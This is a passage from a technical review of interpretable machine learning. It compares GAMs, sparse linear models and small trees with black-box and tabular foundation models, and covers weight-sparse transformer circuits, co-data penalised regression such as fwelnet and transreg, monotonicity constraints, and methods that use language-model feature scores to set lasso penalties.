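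For yes/no outcomes there was no such ranking. The EBM had a slight lead, naive Bayes (a simple method that treats the features as independent) did poorly, and the rest overlapped. Using the Brier score to evaluate predicted probabilities instead of yes/no answers did not change this. The lack of a ranking may be partly due to the smaller number of datasets, which makes real differences harder to detect. On individual datasets, the best and worst methods still differed noticeably, so it is worth trying several.

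The study also bears on the argument that noise favours simple models. All the regression methods scored lower when the outcome was rougher or noisier by one measure, but their ranking changed little, except that k-nearest neighbours suffered more. This is only indirect evidence, because the measure is also affected by sparse data and the study included no black-box models that noise might have hurt more.

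GOSDT, the algorithm that searches for the best small tree, took about 100 times as long to train as a standard tree algorithm. Its trees were much smaller but slightly less accurate. In the first section's example, GOSDT's tree was both smaller and more accurate than CART's, but that result does not hold in general.

Symbolic regression performed worse relative to other methods as datasets grew, and giving it more time did not help. Billa and colleagues think the likely cause is its rule for choosing a formula, which kept selecting short formulas even when there were enough data to support more detailed ones. If they are right, this is a trade-off between simplicity and accuracy within a single method.

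### Can explanations make up for a black box?

In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, Selbæk and Hammer (2026) measured both the accuracy gap and how much of a black box's performance its explanations capture. The black boxes were random forests, boosted trees, neural networks and support vector machines with curved class boundaries. They used 13 real datasets, eight of them with yes/no outcomes, and repeated each test on 20 random splits of the data.

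They also used explanations to make predictions. SHAP, a post hoc method, gives each feature a share of the credit for each prediction. They averaged each feature's shares at each of its values to get a curve, then added the curves together to make predictions, as a GAM does. They did the same with partial dependence plots, which show how a model's average prediction changes as one feature varies, and with LIME, which fits a small linear model around each case.

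| Predictor | AUC |
|---|---|
| Black boxes (average of four) | 0.917 |
| GAM fitted to the data | 0.900 |
| Sum of SHAP curves | 0.895 |
| Sum of partial dependence curves | 0.890 |
| Linear model | 0.883 |
| Sum of LIME curves | 0.845 |

The gap between the black boxes and the GAM is 0.017. If the hospital drew 1,000 random pairs, each with one patient who needed intensive care and one who did not, the black boxes would rank 917 pairs correctly, the GAM 900 and the linear model 883. Replacing straight lines with curves therefore closed half of the gap between the linear model and the black boxes. Adding two-feature terms to the GAM might have closed more. On the other hand, the black boxes' score of 0.917 is an average over four models, and an analyst would normally use the best one.

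Selbæk and Hammer think these results are some evidence against Rudin's advice to avoid black boxes in high-stakes decisions. A hospital that used a black box with SHAP would keep the extra accuracy, and the explanations would convey almost as much about the outcome as the GAM does. They add that the results don't settle the debate, which also depends on whether people can audit and contest decisions.

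Selbæk and Hammer's own results support a stronger objection. Across all 13 datasets, the summed SHAP curves reproduced the black boxes' predictions with an R² of 0.80, so the explanation missed about a fifth of the variation in those predictions. With partial dependence, the R² was 0.70. They attribute the remaining gap in AUC to interactions between features, which no sum of single-feature curves can show. If they are right, the black box's advantage over the GAM comes from the part of the model that the doctor cannot see. With a GAM, the curves are the whole model, so a doctor who disagrees with a prediction can find the curve responsible.

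The researchers also prove that adding up the partial dependence curves gives the best possible additive summary of a black box when the features are independent, but features in real tables seldom are. They removed one dataset because, for one of the black boxes, the summed curves were far worse than predicting the model's average output. They disclose the removal and acknowledge that it excludes a clear case of the failure that, according to their theory, can occur when features are dependent.

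### Tabular foundation models

Stronger black boxes have appeared since most of these comparisons, including tabular foundation models. These are neural networks trained in advance on a huge number of tables, many of them artificial. They take a new table of past cases and predict outcomes for new rows, usually without further training.

*TabArena* (2025), a benchmark of 51 datasets, places the EBM beside an early model of this kind, TabPFNv2. All the entries below are tuned, and each combines several versions of its model:

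| Method | Elo | Average gap to the best method |
|---|---|---|
| RealMLP (neural network) | 1569 | 6.4% |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 1532 | 8.3% |
| TabPFNv2 (foundation model) | 1414 | 8.3% |
| EBM | 1292 | 14.4% |

*Test-Time Compute for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) explains that in Elo, a rating system from chess, the difference between two ratings models how often one method beats the other. On the usual Elo scale, LightGBM's 240-point lead means it should beat the EBM about 80% of the time, and TabPFNv2 should beat the EBM about 67% of the time. Tuning does not explain the difference, since CatBoost, another boosted-tree method, reached 1432 with its default settings. The last column shows how much lower the error of the best method on each dataset was, on average.

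Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports that by September 2026 foundation models had replaced boosted trees as the strongest predictors on standard benchmarks. *TabAbax* (2026) gives October 2026 results for the same benchmark, in which a foundation model called TabFM had an Elo rating of 1781 and LightGBM 1410. Elo ratings depend on which methods take part, so the EBM's 2025 rating of 1292 can't be compared with these. But LightGBM's average gap to the best method had risen from 8.3% to 17.1%, largely because competing methods had improved. Since LightGBM was already well ahead of the EBM, the gap between the EBM and the best black boxes has very probably widened too.

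The new models do less well when the test cases differ from the training cases. Prior Labs, which makes TabPFN, reports that carefully tuned conventional neural networks still led on very large tables and on tests where the new cases came from a later period or an unseen group, such as another hospital. On tables of up to 100,000 rows, TabPFN-3.5 matched the best of these networks. For some of the tests on unseen groups, Prior Labs also gave its models the group each row came from, which differs slightly from the usual procedure.

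### Images, text and language models

Individual pixels, unlike a table's columns, have no meaning on their own. A GAM could draw a curve for every pixel in a chest X-ray, but if the patient stood slightly to the left, the same part of the lung would fall under different curves. Decision trees have a similar problem. According to *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures*, trees cannot outperform neural networks on very large datasets with poorly defined features. One remedy, covered in a later section, is to make a network predict human-named concepts first. Another is to simplify the connections inside the network.

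Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried the second approach in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, has many weights, which set how strongly one unit affects another. In an ordinary "dense" transformer, almost all the weights are nonzero, and it is very hard to follow what any unit does. The researchers trained small transformers on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero, keeping fewer as training went on. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remained nonzero.

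To measure interpretability, they wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two ways to continue a piece of code, such as closing quoted text with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest part of the network that could reach an average loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%, while everything else stayed frozen at its average value. They call this part a circuit, and count a model as more interpretable if its circuits have fewer connections. When sparse and dense models were equally good at predicting code in general, the sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller.

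The circuit for quotation marks has only nine connections. One unit detects that a quotation has opened, and another registers whether the mark was single or double. A later part of the network uses the first signal to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type.

Another circuit tracks whether a list sits inside another list by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over all the preceding text. The researchers predicted that a very long list would dilute this average and make the model choose the wrong closing bracket, and they found that it did. Long lists also caused this error in dense models of similar ability. Being able to predict a mistake from the circuit is stronger evidence of interpretability than a low number of connections.

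Gao and colleagues then varied the sparsity and size of the models. For a model of fixed size, keeping fewer nonzero weights made the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Making the model larger while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improved both. A developer can recover the lost performance with a larger model, but sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computation, in training and in use, as dense models of comparable ability. The researchers had trouble keeping circuits simple in models with more than tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models.

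They also warn that small circuits are not always readable. They chose three circuits that looked simple and examined them by hand, and each took a researcher about a day. In more complex tasks, many units still did several jobs at once. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) tested single weights instead of whole circuits. A substantial share of the nonzero weights in sparse models could be explained individually, far more than in dense models.

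### Why the studies disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from how researchers express the gap. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites work by the statistician David Hand, who found that simple models often achieve more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones on a standard collection of datasets. Selbæk and Hammer's results look similar when measured as improvement over chance, which gives an AUC of 0.5. Their GAM improved on chance by 0.400 and the black boxes by 0.417, so the GAM achieved 96% of the black boxes' improvement. The gap looks larger when measured as the shortfall from a perfect AUC, which was 0.100 for the GAM and 0.083 for the black boxes, or 17% less. That is similar to the EBM's 14.4% gap in *TabArena*, although the benchmark's figure also covers numerical outcomes.

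The size of the measured gap also depends on the choice of datasets. Selbæk and Hammer left out tables made up mostly of yes/no columns. A curve over a column with only two values can capture no more than a single coefficient can, so including those tables would have brought the GAM's results closer to the linear model's. Billa and colleagues removed artificial datasets because many came from physics equations, which would have favoured symbolic regression. They also found that all their regression methods did about equally well when one feature was closely related to the outcome, so a benchmark with many such datasets would make the gap look small. According to *TabPFN-3* (2026), the 51 datasets of *TabArena* come from a pool of 1,053, and a different selection could produce a different ranking.

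Sample size probably explains part of the difference too. The yes/no datasets of Selbæk and Hammer have 270 to 5,404 rows, while those in *TabArena* have 748 to 150,000. A flexible model is more likely to learn interactions without overfitting when it has more rows, which matches the pattern Doohan and colleagues found for neural networks.

Tuning can even reverse a result. The IGANN paper reported that IGANN could beat the EBM, especially on small datasets. Billa and colleagues found the EBM generally stronger, and noted that the earlier study had switched off its two-feature terms. Researchers who propose a new method also have a reason to tune it more carefully than the methods they compare it with, whether or not it is interpretable.

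Finally, the studies disagree on what counts as interpretable. Billa and colleagues measure it by the number of nonzero coefficients in linear models and the number of nodes in trees, and do not compare the two. They treat k-nearest neighbours as interpretable because each prediction can be traced to particular past cases. Kruschel and colleagues score models on six properties, including how smooth their curves are and how easily someone can plot them. Decision trees scored low on this scale, which Billa and colleagues find counterintuitive.

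Judging interpretability by the number of terms in a model gives yet another result. One dataset that Selbæk and Hammer used describes emails with 57 features. A plain GAM for it has 57 curves, and the all-pairs version that Dimitriadis and colleagues favour would add 1,596 surfaces. Counting both models as interpretable will produce a smaller reported accuracy gap than counting only the plain GAM. None of these proxies shows whether a person can use the model, so that has to be tested in experiments with people.

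Because the accuracy gap varies so much, *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* recommends that analysts measure it on their own data, starting with a linear model or a small tree, then trying a GAM, and using something more complex only if the improvement justifies it. The hospital could follow this advice, but it has only 50 patients who needed intensive care. With so few, the standard error of an AUC near 0.9 is about 0.03, so the hospital might be unable to distinguish a gap of 0.017 from no gap.

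## Can information about the features improve a sparse linear model?

The lasso normally penalises every feature equally. An analyst with co-data, which are facts about the features, can use them to penalise promising features less. This can help when a table has many features and few patients, especially if the co-data come from a closely related study. The gains vary a lot between datasets and methods, and some methods give up sparsity to get them.

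### Why an equal penalty can hurt

Suppose the hospital measures 300 blood proteins in 400 patients to predict a numerical measure of lung function, and only five of the proteins matter. If the proteins are standardised and uncorrelated, the lasso moves each protein's unpenalised estimate towards zero by a fixed amount, and sets any estimate within that amount of zero to exactly zero.

If the noise in the outcome has a standard deviation of 1, each estimate has a standard error of 0.05. The largest of the 295 irrelevant estimates is typically about 0.15 by chance, so the lasso has to subtract about 0.15 to remove them all. A relevant protein with an estimate of 0.25 then gets a coefficient of 0.10. With only five irrelevant proteins, subtracting about 0.08 would usually be enough, and the same protein would get a coefficient of 0.17. The irrelevant proteins therefore make the predictions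 worse even though the final model leaves them out.

*Guiding adaptive shrinkage by co-data to improve regression-based prediction and feature selection* (van de Wiel and van Wieringen, 2024) describes two problems with genomic data, this overshrinkage and correlation between features. If two proteins track inflammation, the lasso may keep one and drop the other, and replacing a few patients in the data could reverse the choice. An analyst can repeat the selection on many random resamples of the data and keep the proteins that recur, but this adds no information. An earlier study that favoured one of the two proteins would help decide between them.

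### From co-data to penalties

The methods that van de Wiel and van Wieringen review have three parts:

- a likelihood, which measures how well the coefficients β fit the training data
- a penalty on the coefficients, with its own strength λⱼ for each feature j
- a function λⱼ = f(zⱼ; θ), which turns the co-data zⱼ about feature j into the strength of its penalty

The function is needed because 300 penalties are too many to tune separately: trying ten values for each would give 10³⁰⁰ combinations. The function has only a few adjustable numbers, θ, so the data can determine them fairly reliably. For example, if the co-data divide the proteins into three groups, θ may be three penalties, one for each group.

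The review lists 12 such methods. Some choose θ by cross-validation. Others treat the penalty as a prior, a belief about the coefficients before seeing the outcomes. A heavier penalty means a stronger belief that a coefficient is near zero. Empirical Bayes methods choose the θ that makes the observed outcomes most probable, averaged over the prior distribution of the coefficients.

Co-data can also set the prior probability that a feature belongs in the model. Van de Wiel and van Wieringen simulated 500 people and 10,000 genetic variants, 150 of which affected the outcome. They supplied two kinds of co-data: a group of 500 variants that contained 100 of the relevant ones, and p-values from an imaginary earlier study. Without co-data, every variant had a prior probability of 1%. With co-data, the median rose to 13.6% for relevant variants and fell to 0.3% for irrelevant ones, and the model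 became better at telling them apart. The researchers had built the co-data to be informative, so this shows only that the method can use good co-data.

### The feature-weighted elastic net

Tay and colleagues call their table of co-data Z, and give it one column per source of information. Their feature-weighted elastic net, or fwelnet, turns each feature's row into a penalty in two steps. It first gives feature j a score,

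zⱼ·θ = zⱼ₁θ₁ + … + zⱼₖθₖ

where θₖ is the importance of the kth source. It then converts the scores of all p features into weights:

wⱼ = Σₗ exp(zₗ·θ) / (p exp(zⱼ·θ))

Fwelnet multiplies each feature's share of the elastic net penalty by its weight. Training minimises

½ Σᵢ (yᵢ − β₀ − Σⱼ xᵢⱼβⱼ)² + λ Σⱼ wⱼ [α|βⱼ| + ½(1 − α)βⱼ²]

where α = 1 gives a lasso penalty and α = 0 a ridge penalty.

Suppose the hospital has three features, and an earlier study found only the first, oxygen saturation, to be important. The co-data are then z = (1, 0, 0). With θ = 1, the exponentials are 2.718, 1 and 1, which add up to 4.718. The weights are

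- 4.718 / (3 × 2.718) ≈ 0.58 for oxygen saturation
- 4.718 / (3 × 1) ≈ 1.57 for each of the other two

The penalty on oxygen saturation is therefore a little over a third of the penalty on the others. If θ = 0, every weight is 1 and the method is an ordinary elastic net. If θ = −1, oxygen saturation gets a weight of 2.15 and the others get 0.79, so the method can also reverse the effect of the co-data. The reciprocals of the weights always average 1, so a lighter penalty on one feature requires a heavier one elsewhere. No weight can fall below 1/p, so every feature keeps some penalty.

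The analyst supplies Z, but the algorithm has to find θ. It alternates between θ and the coefficients:

1. Fit an ordinary elastic net for a range of values of λ, with θ = 0.
2. Work out which small change in θ would reduce the objective, averaged over those values of λ, and move θ in that direction.
3. Recalculate the weights and refit the elastic net for every λ.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a few times. Tay and colleagues suggest trying one, two and five passes.

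Only the penalty depends on θ, so step 2 leaves out the misfit and updates θ using the current coefficients. In the example with a lasso penalty, the slope of the objective at θ = 0 is λ times the average size of the three coefficients minus the size of the first. If the first fit gave coefficients of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.2, the average is 0.3 and the slope is −0.3λ. Raising θ reduces the objective, so oxygen saturation gets a lighter penalty. With coefficients of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4, the slope is +0.1λ and θ becomes negative.

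The earlier study therefore influences the model only to the extent that the first fit agrees with it. This protects against useless co-data but makes the method depend on a first fit that may be poor when there are few patients. Tay and colleagues also tried a separate θ for each λ, which was slower and predicted less well. They do not claim that their formula for the weights is the best.

The result is still a sparse linear model, and θ shows which sources of co-data the method relied on. But the coefficients are harder to interpret as evidence. If oxygen saturation has a large coefficient partly because an earlier study led to a lighter penalty, the new model is not fully independent confirmation of that study.

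### How well it works in simulations

Tay and colleagues tested fwelnet on simulated data with 100 training cases. In the first test, 10 of 50 features affected the outcome, and the co-data were the sizes of the true coefficients with noise added. Fwelnet had a lower test error than the lasso, and the improvement grew as the co-data became more accurate. It selected about as many relevant features as the lasso and fewer irrelevant ones.

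The second test had 150 features in 15 groups of 10, and the only co-data was each feature's group. When only one group affected the outcome, fwelnet predicted better than the group lasso, a standard method for grouped features, unless the outcome was very noisy. The group lasso was better when four groups affected the outcome. Choosing α by cross-validation helped fwelnet but made it select many irrelevant features.

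When fwelnet was given ten columns of random numbers as co-data, for 100 features of which 10 mattered, it predicted slightly worse than the lasso and selected features about equally well. Random co-data are a fairly mild test, though. Co-data from a flawed study could point consistently to the wrong features. If those features also had large coefficients by chance in the first fit, fwelnet would penalize them less and make the error worse.

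### Predicting preeclampsia

Preeclampsia is a dangerous complication that affects 5 to 10% of pregnancies. Doctors often diagnose the late-onset form only after 20 weeks, when its signs in the blood are stronger. Tay and colleagues asked whether data from late pregnancy could improve a model that uses blood proteins from the first 20 weeks.

One preeclampsia study split 166 patients into two halves. It trained an elastic net to predict preeclampsia from 219 samples taken after week 20 from the first 83 patients, then trained fwelnet on 116 samples taken at week 20 or earlier from the other 83. Fwelnet used the sizes of the late-pregnancy coefficients as co-data, so a protein with a large coefficient in late pregnancy could get a lighter penalty in the early model. Prediction for a new patient requires only an early sample. Methods that use privileged information, covered in a later section,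 share this advantage.

In 10-fold cross-validation, fwelnet reached an AUC of 0.86 and the lasso 0.80. The researchers kept all samples from each patient in the same fold, so no model was tested on a patient it had been trained on.

The gap of 0.06 probably overstates fwelnet's advantage. Each method produces a curve of AUC against the number of proteins in the model, and the two figures are the highest points on the curves. Choosing the best of many scores on the same folds makes a method look better than it would on new patients. This inflates the lasso's score too, but fwelnet's score is the best from three curves, one each for one, two and five passes. With only 83 patients, each AUC also has a standard error of roughly 0.04 or more.

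The result also depended somewhat on how the researchers split the patients into halves and into folds. When the late-pregnancy model used only a few proteins, it provided little co-data and fwelnet was almost the same as the lasso. Tay and colleagues report that fwelnet never had a lower AUC than the lasso in the splits they tried.

### Using groups of features

Often the only co-data are groups, such as proteins, genes and clinical measurements. The sparse group lasso and the group-adaptive lasso use them differently. With β_g for the coefficients in group g, their penalties are

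sparse group lasso: λ Σⱼ |βⱼ| + λ′ Σ_g √(Σ βⱼ² over j in g)

group-adaptive lasso: Σ_g λ_g (Σ |βⱼ| over j in g)

The sparse group lasso can remove a whole group at once through its second term, but it uses the same two penalty strengths for every group. The group-adaptive lasso estimates a separate strength, λ_g, for each group. If clinical measurements predict well and genes mostly do not, it can penalise the clinical measurements lightly and the genes heavily.

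Van de Wiel and van Wieringen compared the two on simulated data with 200 samples and 2,000 features, which they divided into 3 to 99 equal-sized groups. A third of the groups contained relevant features, and on average about a quarter of the features in those groups were relevant. To make the comparison fair, they had each method select exactly 25 or 50 features. They then scored each selection by how many of the selected features were relevant and how many of the relevant features were selected.

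The group-adaptive lasso did better with few or moderately many groups, and the sparse group lasso did better with many. A separate penalty for each group is more useful when it can be estimated well, and 99 penalties are hard to estimate from 200 samples. The group-adaptive lasso's results also varied more between simulations.

When the researchers scattered the relevant features at random across the groups, the plain lasso did best. Pulling the group penalties towards a common value considerably improved the results of the methods that used them, but they still did worse than the lasso. These simulations measured only feature selection. Van de Wiel and van Wieringen refer to the original papers for evidence on prediction, and cite another study in which co-data made the selected set of features more stable.

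### Transferring the effects themselves

An earlier study may show the direction of an effect as well as its size. Fwelnet does not use the direction, because its penalty treats a coefficient of 0.5 the same as one of −0.5. *Penalized regression with multiple sources of prior effects* (Rauschenberger, Landoulsi and colleagues, 2023) introduced transreg, which uses both direction and size. Transreg needs only the earlier study's coefficients or similar summaries, not its patient records, which privacy rules often protect.

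Transreg first calibrates the earlier effects, since the earlier study may have used a different scale or a slightly different outcome. In exponential calibration, an effect zⱼ becomes

γⱼ = a · sign(zⱼ) |zⱼ|^τ

where the data determine a and τ, neither of which can be negative. The factor a changes the overall scale, and a τ above 1 makes small effects smaller relative to large ones. The alternative, isotonic calibration, keeps the signs and the order of the effects but otherwise lets the data choose their sizes.

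The method also fits an ordinary ridge or lasso model without co-data. It then uses cross-validated predictions to decide how much weight each model deserves. With one earlier study and one ordinary model, the final coefficient of feature j is

βⱼ* = ω₁γⱼ + ω₂β̂ⱼ

Suppose the calibrated effects of three proteins are 0.4, −0.2 and 0.1, the lasso's coefficients are 0.6, 0 and 0, and both weights are 0.5. The final coefficients are then 0.5, −0.1 and 0.05, so the two proteins that the lasso removed are back in the model. Rauschenberger and colleagues acknowledge that combining the lasso with a dense set of earlier effects loses its feature selection, and they advise against choosing the lasso over ridge to make the combined model more interpretable. With thousands of proteins, the combined model is still linear but too large to work through by hand.

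They tested transreg and three other methods on two medical datasets. One used an earlier study of tissue samples to classify cervical lesions from 44 self-collected samples with 9,491 features. The other adapted the preeclampsia data. The table shows how the co-data changed the prediction error (logistic deviance) compared with ridge regression, averaged over ten repetitions, and how many repetitions improved:

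| Method | Uses direction? | Cervical lesions | Preeclampsia |
|---|---|---|---|
| fwelnet | no | −0.12% (7 of 10) | +0.04% (5 of 10) |
| ecpc (ridge with co-data) | no | −1.52% (5 of 10) | −6.87% (6 of 10) |
| xrnet (ridge that shrinks towards prior effects) | yes | +2.59% (3 of 10) | −12.12% (10 of 10) |
| transreg, best version | yes | −9.25% (10 of 10) | −8.33% (9 of 10) |
| transreg, weakest version | yes | +6.56% (0 of 10) | −2.61% (8 of 10) |

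Fwelnet's gain on the preeclampsia data disappeared when Rauschenberger and colleagues tested it, but their test differed from the original study. They used only each patient's earliest sample, compared fwelnet with ridge instead of the lasso, and measured deviance instead of AUC. However, the other methods did benefit from the late-pregnancy data, so the co-data contained useful information that fwelnet did not use in this set-up. The best method differed between the two datasets, and an unsuitable version of transreg made the predictions of cervical lesions worse.

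How closely the earlier studies are related to the new one matters as much as the method. In one simulation, the lasso's error was 17.3% of the error from always predicting the average. With five closely related earlier studies, the two isotonic versions of transreg had errors of 9.6% and 9.8% on the same scale. With five weakly related ones, one version had an error of 14.7%, but the other had an error of 21.3%, which was worse than the lasso's.

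A very large earlier study can make new training almost unnecessary. Rauschenberger and colleagues predicted Parkinson's disease in 790 patients and 766 healthy people, using co-data from a genetic study of about 38,000 patients and 1.4 million others. Transreg predicted better than ridge or the lasso unless the researchers had already narrowed the data to a few highly significant variants. In some cases, adding up the variants with weights from the earlier study did just as well. In those cases, all the detailed knowledge came from the co-data, and the new data served mainly to set the scale of the predictions.

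### Recent applications

Newer methods try to transfer knowledge without losing sparsity. In *Estimating sparse regression models in multi-task learning and transfer learning*, Rauschenberger, Nazarov and Glaab (2025) use effects from an earlier study to set separate penalties for positive and negative coefficients. The earlier effects can then influence the sign of a coefficient without adding the earlier study's coefficients to the model. They report that their method predicts about as well as existing methods but tends to select fewer features, which makes the model easier to interpret.

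Co-data can also come from another outcome in the same patients. *High‐Dimensional Variable Selection With Competing Events Using Cooperative Penalized Regression* (Burk, Bender and Wright, 2025) adapts fwelnet to patients who may die of either of two causes. The method, CooPeR, fits a model for each cause and uses the sizes of one model's coefficients as co-data for the other, alternating between the two a few times.

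In simulations with 400 patients and 5,000 features, some features affected both causes of death. Typically, all the features CooPeR selected from these groups were relevant, compared with between a quarter and half of those selected by the other methods. When no feature affected both causes, CooPeR did about as well as an ordinary penalised model.

Burk and colleagues then applied CooPeR to 301 patients with bladder cancer, of whom 74 died of the cancer and 33 of other causes. CooPeR found six genetic measurements linked to both causes, while the ordinary penalised model found only age. Nobody knows which measurements matter in these patients, and the features CooPeR selected did not lead to clearly better predictions. The comparison used a random forest only to select features. The researchers then fitted the same kind of linear survival model to each method's selection, so the study does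 not measure the performance gap between CooPeR and a black box.

*A Network-Guided Penalized Regression with Application to Proteomics Data* (2025) goes further by removing the penalty entirely from "hub" proteins, which have many links to others in a network, and applying a lasso-type penalty to the rest. The hubs therefore stay in the model whether or not they help predict the outcome. This makes sense if biologists want to adjust for them, but a highly connected protein can still be irrelevant to a particular disease.

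All these methods need someone to collect co-data in a usable form, which van de Wiel and van Wieringen give as one reason analysts seldom use them. A language model can also generate the penalties from the feature names, as the next section explains.

### Constraining the direction of an effect

An expert who knows the direction of an effect but not its size can impose a monotonicity constraint, such as requiring that predicted risk never fall as oxygen saturation drops. The constraint fixes the sign of a coefficient in a linear model and prevents a curve from both rising and falling in a GAM.

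Constraining the signs of coefficients can reduce overfitting. If the hospital knew the direction in which each of its 300 proteins could act, the constraint would set about half of the irrelevant coefficients to zero without any penalty, because their estimates would have the wrong sign by chance. The remaining risk is that the expert is wrong about a feature, or is right about it on its own but wrong about its effect once the model includes other features.

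Weight had this kind of reversed effect in the earlier model of children's ages, which also included height. An analyst who required a positive coefficient for weight would get a coefficient of zero, and the model would be no more accurate than one with height alone.

*Univariate-Guided Sparse Regression* (2025) introduces uniLasso, which imposes this kind of constraint automatically. It first fits a separate regression for each feature, then requires each feature's coefficient in the full model to be zero or have the same sign as in its own regression. The signs come from the training data, so uniLasso uses no metadata. It would drop weight from the model of children's ages, but elsewhere the constraint can have little effect on accuracy. In *Univariate-Guided Sparse Regression for Biobank-Scale High-Dimensional Omics Data* (2025), uniLasso's model for coronary heart disease was over 50%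 sparser than the lasso's, and their test errors differed by 0.001.

*dnamite* (2025) gives a measured example of constraints that come from outside knowledge. The software fits a GAM whose curves come from neural networks. Its developers constrained the curves for age and two scores of a patient's consciousness. The AUC was 0.8484 with the constraints and 0.8521 without them, a loss of about 0.004 in a single comparison. The constrained curves are easier to defend to a doctor, and all three features stayed in the model, which can still be plotted.

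*What's the Price of Monotonicity?* (2025) also found that well-chosen constraints usually reduced performance only slightly in boosted trees for predicting loan defaults. On one large set of loans, the AUC changed by only 0.02%. Poorly chosen constraints could reduce performance much more, and the loss tended to be larger when analysts constrained many features relative to the amount of data.

A model can also satisfy a constraint by hardly using the feature. *Fixing a Model That Learned Worse Cancer Means Lower Risk* (2026) applied seven constraints to a model that predicts whether bladder cancer will return. The constraints removed every case in which a worse tumour lowered the predicted risk. The constrained model had an AUC of 0.723, compared with 0.713 for logistic regression, but the difference was not statistically significant. Tumour stage typically ranked 17th of the 18 features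 in importance, and tumour grade 15th. The model got its accuracy mainly from the 11 features without constraints. A doctor who checked only that predicted risk never fell as stage rose would not learn that stage had almost no effect on the predictions.

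## Can a language model supply the missing knowledge?

The co-data methods in the previous section need somebody to find an earlier study or sort the features into groups. But most tables already have column names and descriptions. A large language model, trained on a huge amount of text, can connect a name like "CRP (mg/L)" with what people have written about inflammation and severe infections.

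*LLM-Select* asked language models to score how important a feature such as "blood pressure" would be for predicting an outcome such as "heart failure". The models saw none of the training data, yet selecting features by these scores was competitive with the lasso.

A language model can score the existing features, write new features for a simple learner, or write the whole classifier. Most of these methods use the language model only during training, so the finished model makes predictions without it.

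### Turning scores into penalties

Zhang, Sagan and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Lasso*, use a language model to set the penalties in a lasso. Their prompt describes the data and the task, then asks for a score from 0.1 to 1 for each feature, with low scores for the most predictive ones. With vⱼ for the score of feature j, the lasso's penalty becomes a weighted one, like those in the previous section:

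λ Σⱼ vⱼ^η |βⱼ|

The exponent η, chosen by cross-validation, sets how strongly the scores affect the model. If oxygen saturation scores 0.2 and haemoglobin 0.8, the penalty on haemoglobin is four times as heavy with η = 1 and 16 times as heavy with η = 2. With η = 0, the penalties are equal and the method is an ordinary lasso.

Zhang and colleagues' method is guaranteed to do no worse than the lasso only on the cross-validation error used to choose η. With few patients, the η with the lowest cross-validation error can still do worse than the lasso on new patients, so their claim that the method can never do worse is too strong.

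They tested the method on gene activity in two types of cancer. The lymphoma data had 1,592 genes and either 130 or 161 samples, depending on the task, and the lung cancer data had 1,000 genes and 1,017 samples. In one version, the language model also had access to passages from OMIM, a database of human genes and diseases. This version made fewer errors than the lasso and other selection methods and used fewer genes.

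Larger language models generally gave better scores, but OpenAI's o1 did worse than GPT-4o, and the OMIM passages made DeepSeek-R1's scores less useful. Simply telling a model to expect very few important genes worked better than explaining the statistics behind the penalty.

The researchers also replaced the names of the 800 most relevant genes with random strings. The language model still scored the strings and made up reasons for the scores. LLM-Lasso remained about as accurate as the lasso, because cross-validation could reduce the influence of the scores. Selecting genes by score alone did worse than selecting them at random.

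### When the scores are partly right

Partly correct scores can do more harm than useless ones. In *LLM Sparsity Prior for Robust Feature Selection*, Skinner, Guo and Li (2026) simulated datasets with 1,000 features, 20 of which affected the outcome. They gave each feature an artificial score from 1 to 5 and varied the quality of the scores from 0.5 (random) to 1 (perfect). At a quality of 0.7 or lower, the error in LLM-Lasso's coefficients was up to 1.64 times the lasso's.

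Even at a quality of 0.7, most of the top scores are wrong because relevant features are so rare here. The formula that generated the scores gives a 5 to about 8 relevant and 69 irrelevant features. With 100 training cases, LLM-Lasso included those irrelevant features 35.6% of the time and never included a relevant feature with a score of 1.

Skinner and colleagues propose a more cautious method, the LLM Sparsity Prior. It builds on spike-and-slab regression, in which each feature is either in the model or has a coefficient of zero. Before seeing the outcomes, the method gives feature j this probability of being in the model:

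θⱼ = s · wⱼ^η / (average of wₖ^η over all features)

Here wⱼ is the language model's score, which is now higher for more important features, and s is the share of features that the analyst expects to matter. Suppose s is 0.02 and four features score 5, 1, 1 and 1. With η = 1, the first feature has a probability of 5% and the others 1% each. With η = 0, all four have 2%.

The method assigns a prior probability of one half to η = 0, so it can ignore the scores if the data contradict them. In the simulations, random scores barely changed its results. Scores with a quality of 0.9 cut the coefficient error to about a quarter in the harder setting.

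The researchers then used unpublished hospital records to predict how much creatinine, a blood marker of kidney injury, would rise after heart surgery. They studied five groups of 163 to 265 patients, with more than 1,060 features each. For comparison, they also asked the language model to estimate the probabilities θⱼ directly. The table gives the mean squared error on held-out patients, multiplied by 100:

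| Method | Over 80 | Female smokers | Black men | Liver disease | Weakened immunity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spike-and-slab | 4.34 | 8.00 | 6.83 | 3.66 | 17.57 |
| with LLM Sparsity Prior | 4.11 | 7.31 | 6.29 | 3.63 | 17.17 |
| with direct estimates | 4.60 | 10.61 | 10.21 | 4.93 | 18.52 |
| Spike-and-slab lasso | 3.81 | 7.17 | 6.31 | 3.49 | 14.30 |
| with LLM Sparsity Prior | 3.79 | 7.04 | 6.29 | 3.61 | 13.71 |
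| with direct estimates | 3.82 | 7.20 | 6.15 | 3.50 | 13.69 |

The direct estimates made ordinary spike-and-slab regression worse in every group, and raised its error by about half for Black men. A direct estimate requires the language model to judge how many features matter as well as which ones. Skinner and colleagues conclude that this naive approach is consistently worse than methods without a language model. But in their table, direct estimates improved the spike-and-slab lasso in two groups and made almost no difference in the other three.

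The LLM Sparsity Prior reduced the error of spike-and-slab regression by 5% on average. But the choice of statistical method mattered more than adding the language model. In four of the five groups, the spike-and-slab lasso without a language model did better than spike-and-slab regression with the prior. The study did not test LLM-Lasso or a black box on these patients.

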